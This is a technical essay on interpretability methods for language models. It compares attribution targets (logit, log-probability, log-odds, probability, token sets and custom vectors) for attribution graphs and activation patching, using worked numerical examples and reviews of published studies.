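The five gradient credits sum to 0.294, so they cannot be parts of the log-probability of Paris, which is −0.139 and can never be positive. They also do not add up to the increase in log-probability that the components produced together. If no component wrote anything, each of the four tokens would have a probability of 25% and $\log p$ would be −1.386. The actual value is 1.248 higher, and the gradient credits sum to less than a quarter of that increase. The removal effects sum to about 0.91, which is also less than the increase.

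Log-probability is a concave function of the logits, so its slope flattens as the target's logit rises above the others. Removing a component moves the model back toward the steeper part of the curve. The fall on removal in one column is therefore never smaller than the gradient credit in the other, and it can be many times larger.

The effect of removing D is six times its credit. While D is active, "the" has a probability of only 0.6%, so lowering its logit slightly further would have almost no effect. Without D, the logit of "the" rises from 4 to 7, equal to London's, and its probability rises to 10.6%. The gradient measures the effect of small changes, but D's change is large. For the same reason, probability weights gave too little credit to the earlier hypothetical feature that lowered the logits of 40,000 tokens by 10.

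### Saturation and log-odds

Suppose another feature, E, adds 5 to the Paris logit and does nothing else. The probability of Paris rises from 87.0% to 99.9%. B still writes the same vector, but its gradient credit falls from 0.259 to 0.002. In the formula, the weights on the target's rivals sum to $1 - p_t$, so every credit shrinks toward zero as the target's probability approaches 1. Measuring B's effect by removing it also gives a small value, because $\log p$ now falls by only 0.006.

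Interpretability researchers call this effect saturation. Heimersheim and Nanda show it in a patching experiment where GPT-2 medium completes a sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The log-probability of the answer levels off after layer 17, around the point where the answer becomes the model's top guess. They note that the model's confidence can still grow a great deal after that, with little change in the log-probability.

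Several recent methods go back to logits to avoid saturation. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which assigns credit to the components of language models, starts from a logit partly because the gradient through the final softmax vanishes when the model is very confident. *GAUGE* (2026) makes the same choice for a classifier that combines several kinds of input, on the grounds that log-probability may underrate informative evidence. Both are right about the gradient, but a raw logit brings back the arbitrary offset shared by all tokens. The log-odds of the target avoid both problems:

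$$\log \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} = z_t - \log \sum_{s \neq t} e^{z_s}.$$

The sum now leaves out the target. The gradient is $u_t$ minus a weighted mean of the rivals' unembedding vectors, with weights $p_s / (1 - p_t)$ that always sum to 1. It is a logit difference whose foil is a probability-weighted blend of all the rivals. In the example, the blend is 91% London, and the credits are 2 for B, 0.27 for A, 0.14 for D and −0.14 for R. Adding E changes none of these credits because the target's logit doesn't appear in the second term. Removing B lowers the log-odds by exactly 2 whether or not E is present.

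Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, argue for log-odds with a more extreme case. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires increasing its logit by 9.22 while the others stay fixed. The probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by 0.01, but the log-odds rise by the full 9.22. They prove that, in general, adding $c$ to one token's logit adds exactly $c$ to its log-odds.

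They needed such a measure because the effects they studied were very large. They told Llama-2-chat models to complete a factual statement truthfully without using a certain word. Forbidding the correct answer lowered its odds more than a thousandfold on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one. To find the components responsible, they ran the 7-billion-parameter model on a prompt that forbade a wrong word and replaced the direct output of each of its 1,057 components, one at a time, with that component's output on a prompt that forbade the right word. They ranked the components by the resulting change in log-odds, and the top 35 together were enough to reproduce the full suppression.

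*Forbidden Facts* found that log-odds effects were close to additive when only a few components were swapped. When many were swapped, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate ones. Log-odds are linear in the target's logit but not in the rivals' logits, so using them as the output target doesn't give an exact split either. In the example, removing A lowers the log-odds by 1.00, almost four times A's gradient credit of 0.27.

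Saturation isn't always a defect, though. With E present, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 99.3% even without B, so a score near zero for B accurately reflects how little this prediction depends on B. Log-odds measure the size of B's contribution toward "Paris", which stays the same even when the model would predict "Paris" without B.

### Three targets with one ranking

Probability itself is the remaining candidate. Its gradient follows from the chain rule, and all three gradients turn out to be multiples of each other:

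$$\nabla p_t = p_t\,\nabla \log p_t = p_t(1 - p_t)\,\nabla \log \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}.$$

The multipliers are positive and the same for every feature, so at a single point, probability, log-probability and log-odds rank all features identically. B's credit is 0.225 for probability, 0.259 for log-probability and 2 for log-odds, and A's is 13.6% of B's in every case.

The same algebra appears in work on image classifiers. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) studies Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to produce a heatmap of the image regions behind a classification. The paper proves that a heatmap based on a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit heatmap and each rival class's. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, also tried log-probability. In an illustrative example,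 the resulting Grad-CAM maps were barely distinguishable from those for probability.

When an attribution graph has one output node, the pruning step scales the edges into that node to sum to 1, which removes any common multiplier. By the identity, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds differ only by such a multiplier, so *circuit-tracer* produces the same pruned graph from any of them, and saturation does no harm beyond possible rounding errors. In the example, B would have 79% of the direct influence, A 11%, and D and R 5% each, whereas A and B had a third each with the demeaned logit.

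Removing features one at a time on a single prompt also gives the same ranking whether the target is probability, log-probability or log-odds. The last two rise whenever probability rises, so the feature whose removal leaves Paris least likely comes first under all three.

This agreement no longer holds when the analyst adds up credits from several predictions, because each prediction has its own multiplier. The choice of target then determines how much confident predictions count relative to uncertain ones. Under log-probability, a feature's credit gets 50 times as much weight on a prompt where the model is 50% sure of the target as on one where it is 99% sure. The ratio is about 25 under probability, and the two prompts count equally under log-odds.

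The best evidence that this matters comes from the related problem of finding the training documents behind a model's answer. The standard methods compare the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of each document's loss, which is a sum over the document's tokens. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) points out that when a model has learned a fact well, it assigns high probability to the token that states the fact. The factor $1 - p$ is then close to zero, so the most relevant token contributes almost nothing to the sum. Switching the loss from log-probability to log-odds removes that factor.

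They tested the change from log-probability to log-odds on models they had taught invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents using log-probability and 35% using log-odds. With log-odds and only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document counted, it recovered all of them. On a separate benchmark of real facts, they deleted the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured the loss in accuracy. With a method called TRAK, the largest deletion reduced accuracy by 40% using log-odds, compared with 8% using log-probability.

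*TRAK* (2023) used log-odds in its calculation because linear models approximate them well, then multiplied each document's score by a factor close to $1 - p$ to get back to the ordinary loss. Yu and colleagues later dropped this factor. Their gradients are with respect to the model's weights rather than its features, but the multiplier is the same, so an average of feature credits over many prompts should be just as sensitive to it.

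### Following a path instead of a single slope

The three targets can also give conflicting attributions for a single prediction if the method uses gradients from more than one point. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual state. A component's credit is the dot product of its contribution with that average. These credits sum to the total change in the target, which restores additivity.

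For the example, let the baseline be the state in which no component writes anything, and turn all five up together from zero to full strength. The integrals come to:

| Component | Credit for log-probability | Credit for probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| R | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| Total | 1.25 | 0.62 |

The totals match the rise in log-probability from −1.386 to −0.139 and the rise in probability from 25% to 87%. But the two columns are no longer proportional. A has 63% of B's credit for log-probability and 54% for probability. Early on the path, all four tokens are about equally likely, and A contributes most by raising Paris relative to "the" and "banana". Later, London is almost the only other likely token, and A contributes little. The probability target multiplies each slope of the log-probability by the current probability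 of Paris, which is lowest at the start, so it gives less weight to the part of the path where A contributes most.

That is enough to reverse a ranking. If B were split into two features, one adding 1.2 to the Paris logit and the other 0.8, the larger one would get an attribution of 0.46 for log-probability, just below A's 0.48, but 0.24 for probability, just above A's 0.22.

The integral has a simple form for any softmax output. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses it to divide up a single attention weight, which is also one entry of a softmax, and approximates it with 64 steps. *DeltaTrace* (2026) gets an exact split of the change in log-probability without integrating. In place of the current probabilities, its rule weights each token by the logarithmic mean of its probabilities $p_0$ at the baseline and $p_1$ at the end,

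$$\ell = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{\log p_1 - \log p_0},$$

and rescales the weights to sum to 1. On the example this gives B 0.76, A 0.49 and D 0.24, nearly the same as the integral. Both methods depend on the baseline, however, and a different one would give different credits for the same prediction.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured how much the choice of target changes the ranking of prompt tokens in the language model OLMoE-1B-7B, using 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset. Nguyen scored each prompt token's contribution to a generated token with integrated gradients, starting from all-zero token embeddings. Only the target changed, between the generated token's logit, its log-probability and its probability. The table compares the resulting rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones,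 and by the overlap between their top five tokens.

| Targets compared | Spearman correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Log-probability and probability have the lowest agreement of any pair of targets, even though they can't disagree at any single point. Nguyen explains that the probability gradient is the log-probability gradient multiplied by the token's probability. This scaling matters only because the method integrates over a path. In a large vocabulary, a token's probability may be close to zero along most of the path, and the integrated credits for the probability target then come mainly from the short stretch where the token becomes likely.

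The figures probably overstate the difference between the targets, because the integration was inaccurate on this model. OLMoE sends each token through a few of many "expert" subnetworks, and the selection can change abruptly as the embeddings move along the path. The gradients don't capture the effect of those changes. In a test on 60 of the questions with the logit as target, the credits missed the true change by a median of 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Holding the choice of experts fixed reduced the error with 200 steps to 17%. Two rankings for the same target might therefore disagree somewhat if they used different numbers of steps. Comparing such rankings would show how much of the 0.47 is due to the target.

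The rankings were still informative. Deleting prompt tokens in the order of their credits beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens. How well the credits added up correlated only weakly (−0.26) with how well a ranking did on this test. Additivity is therefore useful for reading credits as shares of a total, but it is weak evidence about whether the ranking is right.

### Testing the quantity the credits explain

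Nguyen concludes that a test of an attribution should change only the inputs that can receive credit and measure the change in the same score that the credits explain. The attribution's "contract" specifies those inputs and that score, along with which output the attribution concerns, what the analyst holds fixed, and how the model generates its output. If the credits explain a logit and the test records a probability, a bad result could mean that the credits are wrong or that the logit and the probability moved differently.

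Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated a study of image classifiers that compared explanations of a class's logit with explanations of its probability. On nine networks, they shifted each image's pixels slightly in the direction each explanation indicated. Explanations of the raw logit, or of the logit with the other classes subtracted equally, raised the logit. Explanations that weighted the other classes by probability, or subtracted only the strongest one, raised the probability and the accuracy. Each kind of explanation did well on the quantity it targeted, so which kind looks better depends on the measure a researcher chooses.

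They also ran a more practical test, on images where the network gave its second choice a probability above 10%. They kept only the regions that an explanation marked as evidence for the second choice and blurred the rest. Before blurring, the second choice had on average 29% of the top two classes' combined probability. Keeping the regions from the logit-based Grad-CAM map raised this to 46%, and keeping those from the probability-based map raised it to 76%. The probability-based map was clearly better at finding what separates two close candidates. The 10% threshold excluded predictions near saturation, so the result doesn't show how the two maps would compare on predictions of 99.9%.

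By Nguyen's rule, Chen and colleagues tested a different quantity from the one they explained. Their attribution scores decomposed a demeaned logit, but their test measured a probability. This mismatch did little visible harm, since AttnLRP still passed the test almost every time, but it would make a failure hard to interpret.

### What probability hides in patching experiments

The choice of score matters as much when researchers change a model's activations and measure the result directly. In the standard early comparison, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted the subject's name, and then restored the original activations of a few layers at one token position. An earlier study had concluded that the model retrieves such facts mainly at the subject's last token. To check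 this, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of restoring activations at that token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens.

Swapping another landmark into the prompt gave a ratio of the effect at the last token to the effect at the middle tokens of 4.33 when measured with probability and 1.22 with the logit difference. Adding random noise to the subject instead gave ratios of 1.74 and 0.77, so with the logit difference the effect was larger at the middle tokens. The strong concentration at the last token therefore came largely from the choice of measure.

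The shape of the softmax probably explains much of the gap. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 1%. Adding 2 to its logit raises that to about 7%, and adding 4 raises it to about 36%. The second effect is twice the first in logits but almost six times the first in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A token at 0.2% rises to 1.5%, while a token at 50% rises to 88%.

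Components that harm the right answer can also be hard to detect using probability. Zhang and Nanda looked for such components in the two-names task, where two attention heads in GPT-2 small are known to make the correct name less likely. With the spoiled prompt, that name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's, which for harmful heads meant a fall of at least 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by 0.022 and went undetected. When they replaced all the names in the prompt with unrelated ones, the correct name started at a probability of 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability but both using the logit difference.

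This argument counts against probability when the starting value is low, but it doesn't apply to log-probability. The undetected head cut the name's average probability from about 3% to 0.8%, nearly a factor of four, which would be a sizable drop in log-probability. Log-probability is instead insensitive when the answer is already almost certain. In the version of the test that used noise, the name's average probability was 13%, which left more room for it to fall, and probability detected both harmful heads.

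### The case for probability

Unlike any logit, probability directly determines the model's output. When a program samples a model's next word, a rise in a word's probability from 50% to 88% changes what users see, while a rise from 0.2% to 1.5% rarely does, although both require the same 2-point increase in the logit. Lerma and Lucas also argue that because the training loss depends on the probabilities, the gradient of the target's probability is enough to capture how a component affects the loss on a correct prediction. The gradient of the target's logit is not enough, because the loss also depends on every other logit. They generally recommend probabilities, except for methods that use the slope at one point, where saturation can wipe out the signal.

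*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses both logits and probabilities to study how models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions. It uses logits because each component adds to them directly and because they can reveal components that demote an answer. It uses probabilities because they show how the answer letters stand relative to the rest of the vocabulary, which determines what the model generates. Probabilities also put different models on a common scale from 0 to 1, whereas the size of logits varies from model to model, and they distinguish changes specific to the answer letters from changes that affect the whole vocabulary.

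The last reason counts against a raw logit, but it doesn't favor probability over log-probability, log-odds or logit differences. Unlike those targets, probability gives a sense of how much a change matters in practice. In the example, removing B lowers the probability of Paris from 87% to 48%, level with London, so about 39 in every 100 sampled answers would change from "Paris" to something else. Removing A would change about 16, and removing D about 9. With E present, removing B would change fewer than one, even though it lowers the log-odds by the same 2 points.

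## Several likely tokens at once

If removing a feature would turn many sampled answers from "Paris" into "London", an analyst may want to explain both tokens together. Attribution graphs do so by default. Ameisen and colleagues take the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 95%, or until they have ten. Each token gets its own output node, and the edges into that node divide up its demeaned logit, which is its logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* library follows the same rule but lets users change the number of tokens.

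In the running example, "Paris" has a probability of 87.0%, below the 95% threshold. Adding "London" brings the total to 98.8%, so the graph has output nodes for those two tokens and none for "the" or "banana". On the acronym prompt, "dag" has a probability of 99.2%, so the rule stops after one token and the graph explains a single demeaned logit. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the 95% threshold arbitrarily and that fewer than three tokens usually reach it in the cases they study.

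The exact threshold matters little as long as the selected tokens' combined probability reaches it. The omitted tokens then have a combined probability of at most 5%. Because the software weights output nodes by probability, adding nodes for the omitted tokens would change any feature's share of the direct influence by at most five percentage points. If the ten-token limit ends the selection before the threshold is reached, the change could be larger.

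### How pruning combines the output nodes

Each output node has its own set of edges, but the pruning step uses a single score for each feature. The software calculates each feature's influence on each output node separately, using the absolute values of the edges scaled to sum to 1, as it does for a single output. It then multiplies each influence by the probability of that node's token and adds the results.

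Counting only the direct edges $e_{k \to t}$ from component $k$ to output token $t$, the score is

$$I_k = \sum_t p_t\,\frac{|e_{k \to t}|}{\sum_j |e_{j \to t}|}.$$

The table works this out for the example.

| Component | Edge to Paris | Edge to London | Share of Paris | Share of London | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.429 | 0.341 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.333 | 0.143 | 0.307 |
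| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.170 |
| R | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.170 |

A and B had equal scores when Paris was the only output. Now A scores higher, although only B affects the choice between the two cities. B's score also falls relative to A's as the cities' probabilities get closer. If R added 2 to London's logit, the two cities would be equally likely, and the scores would be 0.36 for A and 0.22 for B.

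D and R get the same score, although D raises both answers relative to the average token and R lowers both. By default, the software keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the total influence. A and B together account for 66%, so D and R are the next candidates, and the score provides no basis for preferring D.

The software uses absolute values because, if it added up signed paths, strong effects in opposite directions could cancel out and the feature would vanish from the graph. The score therefore measures how strongly a feature affects the outputs, regardless of direction. This is reasonable for deciding which features to draw, but misleading if an analyst reads it as a ranking of which features helped the answer.

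The edges keep their signs, so an analyst can still recover the logit difference by subtracting one edge from the other. For B this gives 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, and for A it gives 0, as it did when London was the foil. But both edges have to remain after pruning. After choosing the nodes, the software keeps the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. In the example, if it kept all the components with any influence when choosing nodes, it would then remove only the edge from B to London.

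The weights can also affect which parts of the graph the software computes. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output nodes and work backward through whichever features have the most influence so far. *circuit-tracer* has a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes, so on a long prompt it may never trace the inputs of a low-scoring feature.

### "A" or "an"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a case in which features shared by two answers probably crowd out the ones that decide between them. In addition to rhymes, the paper tested whether Qwen-3 models choose an article to fit a noun they have not yet written. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models always chose "a",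 which is more common in English.

To find features that represent the planned noun, the researchers looked at features active on the last word of the prompt. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it directly promoted the noun or the start of it, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They then measured how much of the graph's influence on the output passed through these features. The share was larger when a model correctly chose "an" than when it failed to, but it was never large. The researchers think much of the influence passes through features that detect the need for an article and promote "a" and "an" together.

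Suppose one feature adds 5 to the logits of both "a" and "an", and a planning feature adds 1 to the logit of "an" alone. If the target is a token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, the planning feature gets one sixth of the influence on "an" and almost none of the influence on "a", because the vocabulary is so large that the average barely changes. If the target is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a", the planning feature gets all the influence, because the first feature's contributions cancel.

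Interventions showed that the planning features affect the prediction despite their small share. Setting them to zero on prompts the models had got right lowered the probability of the correct article, and multiplying them by five on prompts the models had got wrong raised it. Both effects were mostly limited to prompts that called for "an", where the model has to choose the less common article. The interventions also affected the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these models seem to have part of the mechanism even though they often choose the wrong article.

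The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all other features, which left only the direct path from the planning features to the output. The planning features therefore work partly by activating later features that promote an article. A target of "an" minus "a" would still capture this indirect route, because a graph includes paths through intermediate features. It would remove only the influence that favours both articles equally.

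### One target for a whole set

Giving each token its own node is not the only way to explain several tokens. An analyst can instead choose a set of tokens $S$ and explain the logarithm of its total probability, $P_S = \sum_{t \in S} p_t$. Written in terms of logits, this is

$$\log P_S = \log \sum_{t \in S} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_s e^{z_s}.$$

Each term is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and the gradient of such a term is a weighted mean of the unembedding vectors. The second term gives the mean over the whole vocabulary, as it did for a single log-probability. The first gives the mean over the set, with weights that sum to 1 within it:

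$$\nabla_x \log P_S = \sum_{t \in S} \frac{p_t}{P_S}\,u_t - \sum_s p_s u_s.$$

If the set contains one token, this is the gradient of that token's log-probability. If the set contains the whole vocabulary, the two means are equal and the gradient is zero, because the total probability is always 1.

For the set of Paris and London, the credits are 0.035 for A, 0.021 for B, 0.018 for D, −0.018 for R and 0 for C. A has the highest credit because it raises both cities. B raises only Paris, but that still increases the probability that the model will name one of the two cities. R's credit is now correctly negative, because R raises "the" and so lowers the probability of both cities.

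The credits are again small because the gradient equals $1 - P_S$ times the difference between the mean over the set and the mean over the remaining tokens, and here $1 - P_S$ is only 0.012. Using the log-odds of the set, $\log \frac{P_S}{1 - P_S}$, removes this factor and gives credits of 3 for A, 1.76 for B, 1.5 for D and −1.5 for R.

A set target also makes it possible to split the explanation of a single token into two questions. The log-probability of Paris is the log-probability of getting one of the two cities plus the log-probability of Paris given that it is one of them:

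$$\log p_{\text{Paris}} = \log P_S + \log \frac{p_{\text{Paris}}}{P_S}.$$

The gradient credits split in the same way.

| Component | One of the two cities | Paris, given one of the two | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |
| B | 0.021 | 0.238 | 0.259 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.018 | 0 | 0.018 |
| R | −0.018 | 0 | −0.018 |

All of A's credit comes from making the model name a city, and almost all of B's comes from the choice between the cities. The split also holds when the analyst removes a component. Removing B lowers the log-probability of Paris by 0.603, of which 0.037 comes from the model being less likely to name one of the cities and 0.566 from it being less likely to choose Paris among them.

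When the set credits are scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1, as in pruning, A has 39% of the direct influence, B has 23%, and D and R have 19% each. With separate output nodes, A had 34%, B had 31%, and D and R had 17% each. The order is the same here, but the two methods can disagree sharply on larger sets. With separate nodes, the software takes the absolute value of a feature's effect on each token and then averages, whereas with a set target it averages first, so the effects of a feature that raises some members and lowers others can cancel out.

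Either kind of target can be used in an attribution graph. For a set of tokens, the user computes the gradient at the model's current state and passes it to *circuit-tracer* as a custom vector.

### Spelling variants

A set target is particularly useful when several tokens mean the same thing. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space or a capital letter, so a model can put nearly all its probability on one word but split it among that word's tokens. The tokenizer in the acronym example, however, handles capitals with a special marker token, so "DAG" and "dag" share one output token.

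Suppose the second token in the example were another spelling of "Paris" instead of "London". The numbers would stay the same, but A would now supply the answer and B would determine its spelling. An analyst who explained the log-probability of the most likely spelling would give B a credit of 0.259 and A only 0.035, and would conclude that the spelling feature mattered most. If the set included both spellings, A would rank first.

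The separate-node rule also ranks A first here, but only narrowly, because it still credits B for lowering the second spelling relative to the average. If the model also gave some probability to London, an analyst could put all of London's spellings in another set and use the difference between the two sets' log-probabilities as the target. This extends the logit difference to answers with more than one spelling. The gradient of this target is the weighted mean over one set minus the weighted mean over the other.

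The analyst has to decide which tokens belong in the set, which isn't always obvious. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that promotes various sports and has "lac", the first piece of "lacrosse", among its top tokens. A set of sports would need to include "lac", although it could begin a different word on another prompt.

### Any year after 1711

Some prompts have many correct answers. In the greater-than task, a model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and must supply the next two digits. Any number from 12 to 99 makes sense, so an explanation of "18" alone would leave out the other correct answers. When Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied this task in GPT-2 small in 2023, they measured the total probability of the years after the starting year minus the total probability of the others. They found neurons that together promote the later years and suppress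 earlier ones.

If the model gave all its probability to two-digit years, this difference would rank features at a single point in the same way as the log-odds of the later years. If some of the probability goes to other tokens, a feature that raises every year's logit equally takes probability from those tokens, which widens the gap when the later years are already ahead. The feature then gets credit even though it doesn't favor later years over earlier ones. Subtracting the log-probability of the earlier years from that of the later years removes this credit, because the feature raises both by the same amount.

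In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire revisited the task with an attribution graph. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. They built a graph for the 1711 prompt, took the ten most likely output tokens, and selected the 16 features with the strongest edges for each token, which gave 160 features before removing duplicates. They then ran about 100 prompts with different starting years and calculated how much each selected feature added to the logit of every possible answer.

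Several of the features clearly suited the task. One promoted years above roughly 15 and strongly suppressed lower ones. Another was active only for starting years from 06 to 14, where it promoted answers between 10 and about 30. But others seemed to have little to do with the comparison. A feature that promoted even numbers after an odd starting year ranked sixth of 146 for the answer "20", and one that promoted small numbers ranked 14th of 137.

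The choice of target may be part of the reason. Suppose a parity feature adds 1 to the logit of every even year and subtracts 1 from that of every odd year, while a comparison feature adds 0.3 to the logit of every year after 11. If all ten output tokens are later years, the parity feature's edges all have an absolute value of 1, so it gets 77% of the two features' combined influence. If the target is instead the log-probability of the later years minus that of the earlier ones, the comparison feature gets 0.3, and the parity feature gets zero provided that even and odd years are about equally likely in both sets.

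Goodfire instead suggests combining scores from many prompts so that distracting features drop out. In a joint summary of work by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues similarly describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph for one prompt can show how the model got from 1711 to a later year, but not how it compares years in general. Using many prompts and using a set target address different problems. A parity feature that acted on every prompt would still rank highly if the analyst averaged the absolute sizes of its edges to single years. Ranking Goodfire's features against the set of later years would show how many of the distractors come from explaining each year separately.

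A smaller problem is that Goodfire reads positive values in the replication's heatmaps as promotion and negative ones as suppression. The heatmaps show contributions to raw logits, which have an arbitrary offset, so only the differences between years are meaningful. Measuring each value against the average over all years would set the zero point.

### Adding up the top five logits

A simpler way to combine several tokens is to add up their logits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum as the target in a case study of how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state containing a given city. The paper traces the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, which avoids the errors of a trained substitute. It computes attribution scores with a version of relevance propagation that holds attention patterns and normalization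 fixed.

Arora and colleagues write that they follow Ameisen and colleagues in attributing from the top logits, but their target is quite different. Ameisen and colleagues subtract the average logit and weight each output by its probability, while Arora and colleagues add up the five highest raw logits with equal weights. The fifth token therefore counts as much as the first, even if its probability is close to zero, and the arbitrary offset shared by all logits counts five times.

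For the top two tokens in the example, this target gives C a credit of 8, A 6, B 2, and D and R 0. C gets half the total for raising every logit equally. B's credit is low because it raises the logit of only one of the two tokens. If the sum also included "the", C would get 12, and D would get −3 for suppressing a competitor of Paris.

The offset also affects how many neurons enter the circuit. Arora and colleagues keep a neuron if its credit is at least 0.5% of the summed logits. A larger shared offset raises that threshold without changing any probability. In a model like GPT-2, where the top logits can be around −100, the sum would be about −500 and the threshold −2.5, so a neuron with no effect would be kept. The formula therefore depends on Llama's logits being positive.

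Even so, the method found neurons that influence the answer. On the question about Dallas, it selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of one group at a time altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. On most of a set of 50 questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

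These tests support the groups the researchers picked, but they don't show that the target ranked the 257 neurons well. The researchers also excluded 12 neurons from the circuits by hand. Repeating the attribution with the log-probability of the correct answer as the target would show how many of the remaining neurons were included only because they raise the logits of all five top tokens.

In their main comparison of neurons with learned features, Arora and colleagues used the logit difference between singular and plural verb forms. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of that difference with the other neurons' activations set to averages. This evidence that small neuron circuits can explain a behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the sum of five logits.

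### When the shortlist leaves out too much

The default rule works best when the model has one or two likely continuations. Ameisen and colleagues also evaluated their method on random text, restricted to tokens the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. For these tokens, the rule always needs at least two output nodes and may need many more.

When the distribution is flat, the ten most likely tokens can cover little of it. If a model split its probability equally among the 88 years from 12 to 99, any ten of them would have 11% of the total. Ordinary text can have a milder form of the same problem. If the probability of each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 were inversely proportional to its rank, the top ten would have 26% of the total.

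Pruning hides this gap because the software divides each node's influence by the total before applying the 80% threshold. The nodes it keeps account for about 80% of the influence on the ten chosen tokens, however little of the probability those tokens cover. In the 26% case, nearly three quarters of the probability has no output node. An analyst can spot the problem by adding up the probabilities shown on the output nodes.

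Raising the limit adds little computation, because the software needs only one backward pass for each output node, and a large graph may already require thousands of passes for its features. But with 50 or 100 output nodes, features that merely shift probability among similar tokens would still score highly, as the parity feature did. If the likely tokens have something in common, such as being years or cities, targeting them as a set gives a clearer answer. If they don't, it may be better to explain them one at a time.

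The rule can also exclude a single token that matters. Suppose R lowered London's logit by 2 in the example. Paris would rise to 96.9% and London would fall to 1.8%. The rule would then select only Paris, so the graph would not explain London, although the model would still output it about 18 times in 1,000 samples. Those samples could be the ones worth explaining if London were a dangerous mistake.

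Lowering London's probability removes its output node from the graph. Even if the analyst raised the 95% threshold to bring the node back, its edges would count for less than 2% of the pruning score, so features that matter only for London would probably still disappear. To keep those features, the analyst would have to make London the only output node or use London's logit minus Paris's as the target.

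The experiment with "a" and "an" shows why this can matter for a model's errors. If a small Qwen model gives "a" a 97% probability where "an" is correct, the default graph explains only "a". Features that represent "accountant" and push toward "an" may be active, but they can get little credit in a graph that leaves out "an". With "an" minus "a" as the target, the graph would show how strongly features pushed toward "an" and which features outweighed them.

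## Targets that are not a next token

A model can also represent something that it isn't about to say. Suppose a prompt quotes an insult from a harassment report and then continues with "The platform", and the model predicts "removed". A graph traced back from "removed" can show why the model predicted that word, but it may attribute little to the features that detected the insult. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) uses this example to argue that analysts sometimes need a target other than a token.

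The algebra of attribution allows this. Since the final state $x$ is a sum of what the components wrote, any vector $v$ of the right size gives a target that splits in the same way as a logit:

$$v \cdot x = \sum_k v \cdot c_k.$$

The same split works at an earlier layer if the sum includes only what the network has written up to that layer. If the quantity of interest isn't linear, its gradient can serve as $v$, as it did for log-probability. *ADAG* (2026), a system that describes attribution graphs automatically, likewise defines a neuron's credit as its activation times the gradient of a chosen scalar.

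A feature can also be the target, because each feature in an attribution graph already has an input vector. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses this to trace the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], which has no next token. Its validation covered 86 graphs, each ending in a single feature. Of these features, 51 were in the part of the network that processes the image and 35 were in the part that processes the text.

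At the end of a language model, a target defined by a custom vector $v$ is normally equivalent to some weighted combination of logits, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the state has dimensions and the unembedding vectors therefore normally span the whole space. A target at an earlier layer differs more from a logit target, because later layers may not carry what it measures through to the output.

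### Custom vectors in circuit-tracer

Version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer*, the library by Hanna and colleagues, has separate target types for token logits and custom vectors, and includes a demonstration notebook for both. Its command-line options cover only the number of output tokens and their combined probability, so an analyst who wants a custom vector has to call the library from Python.

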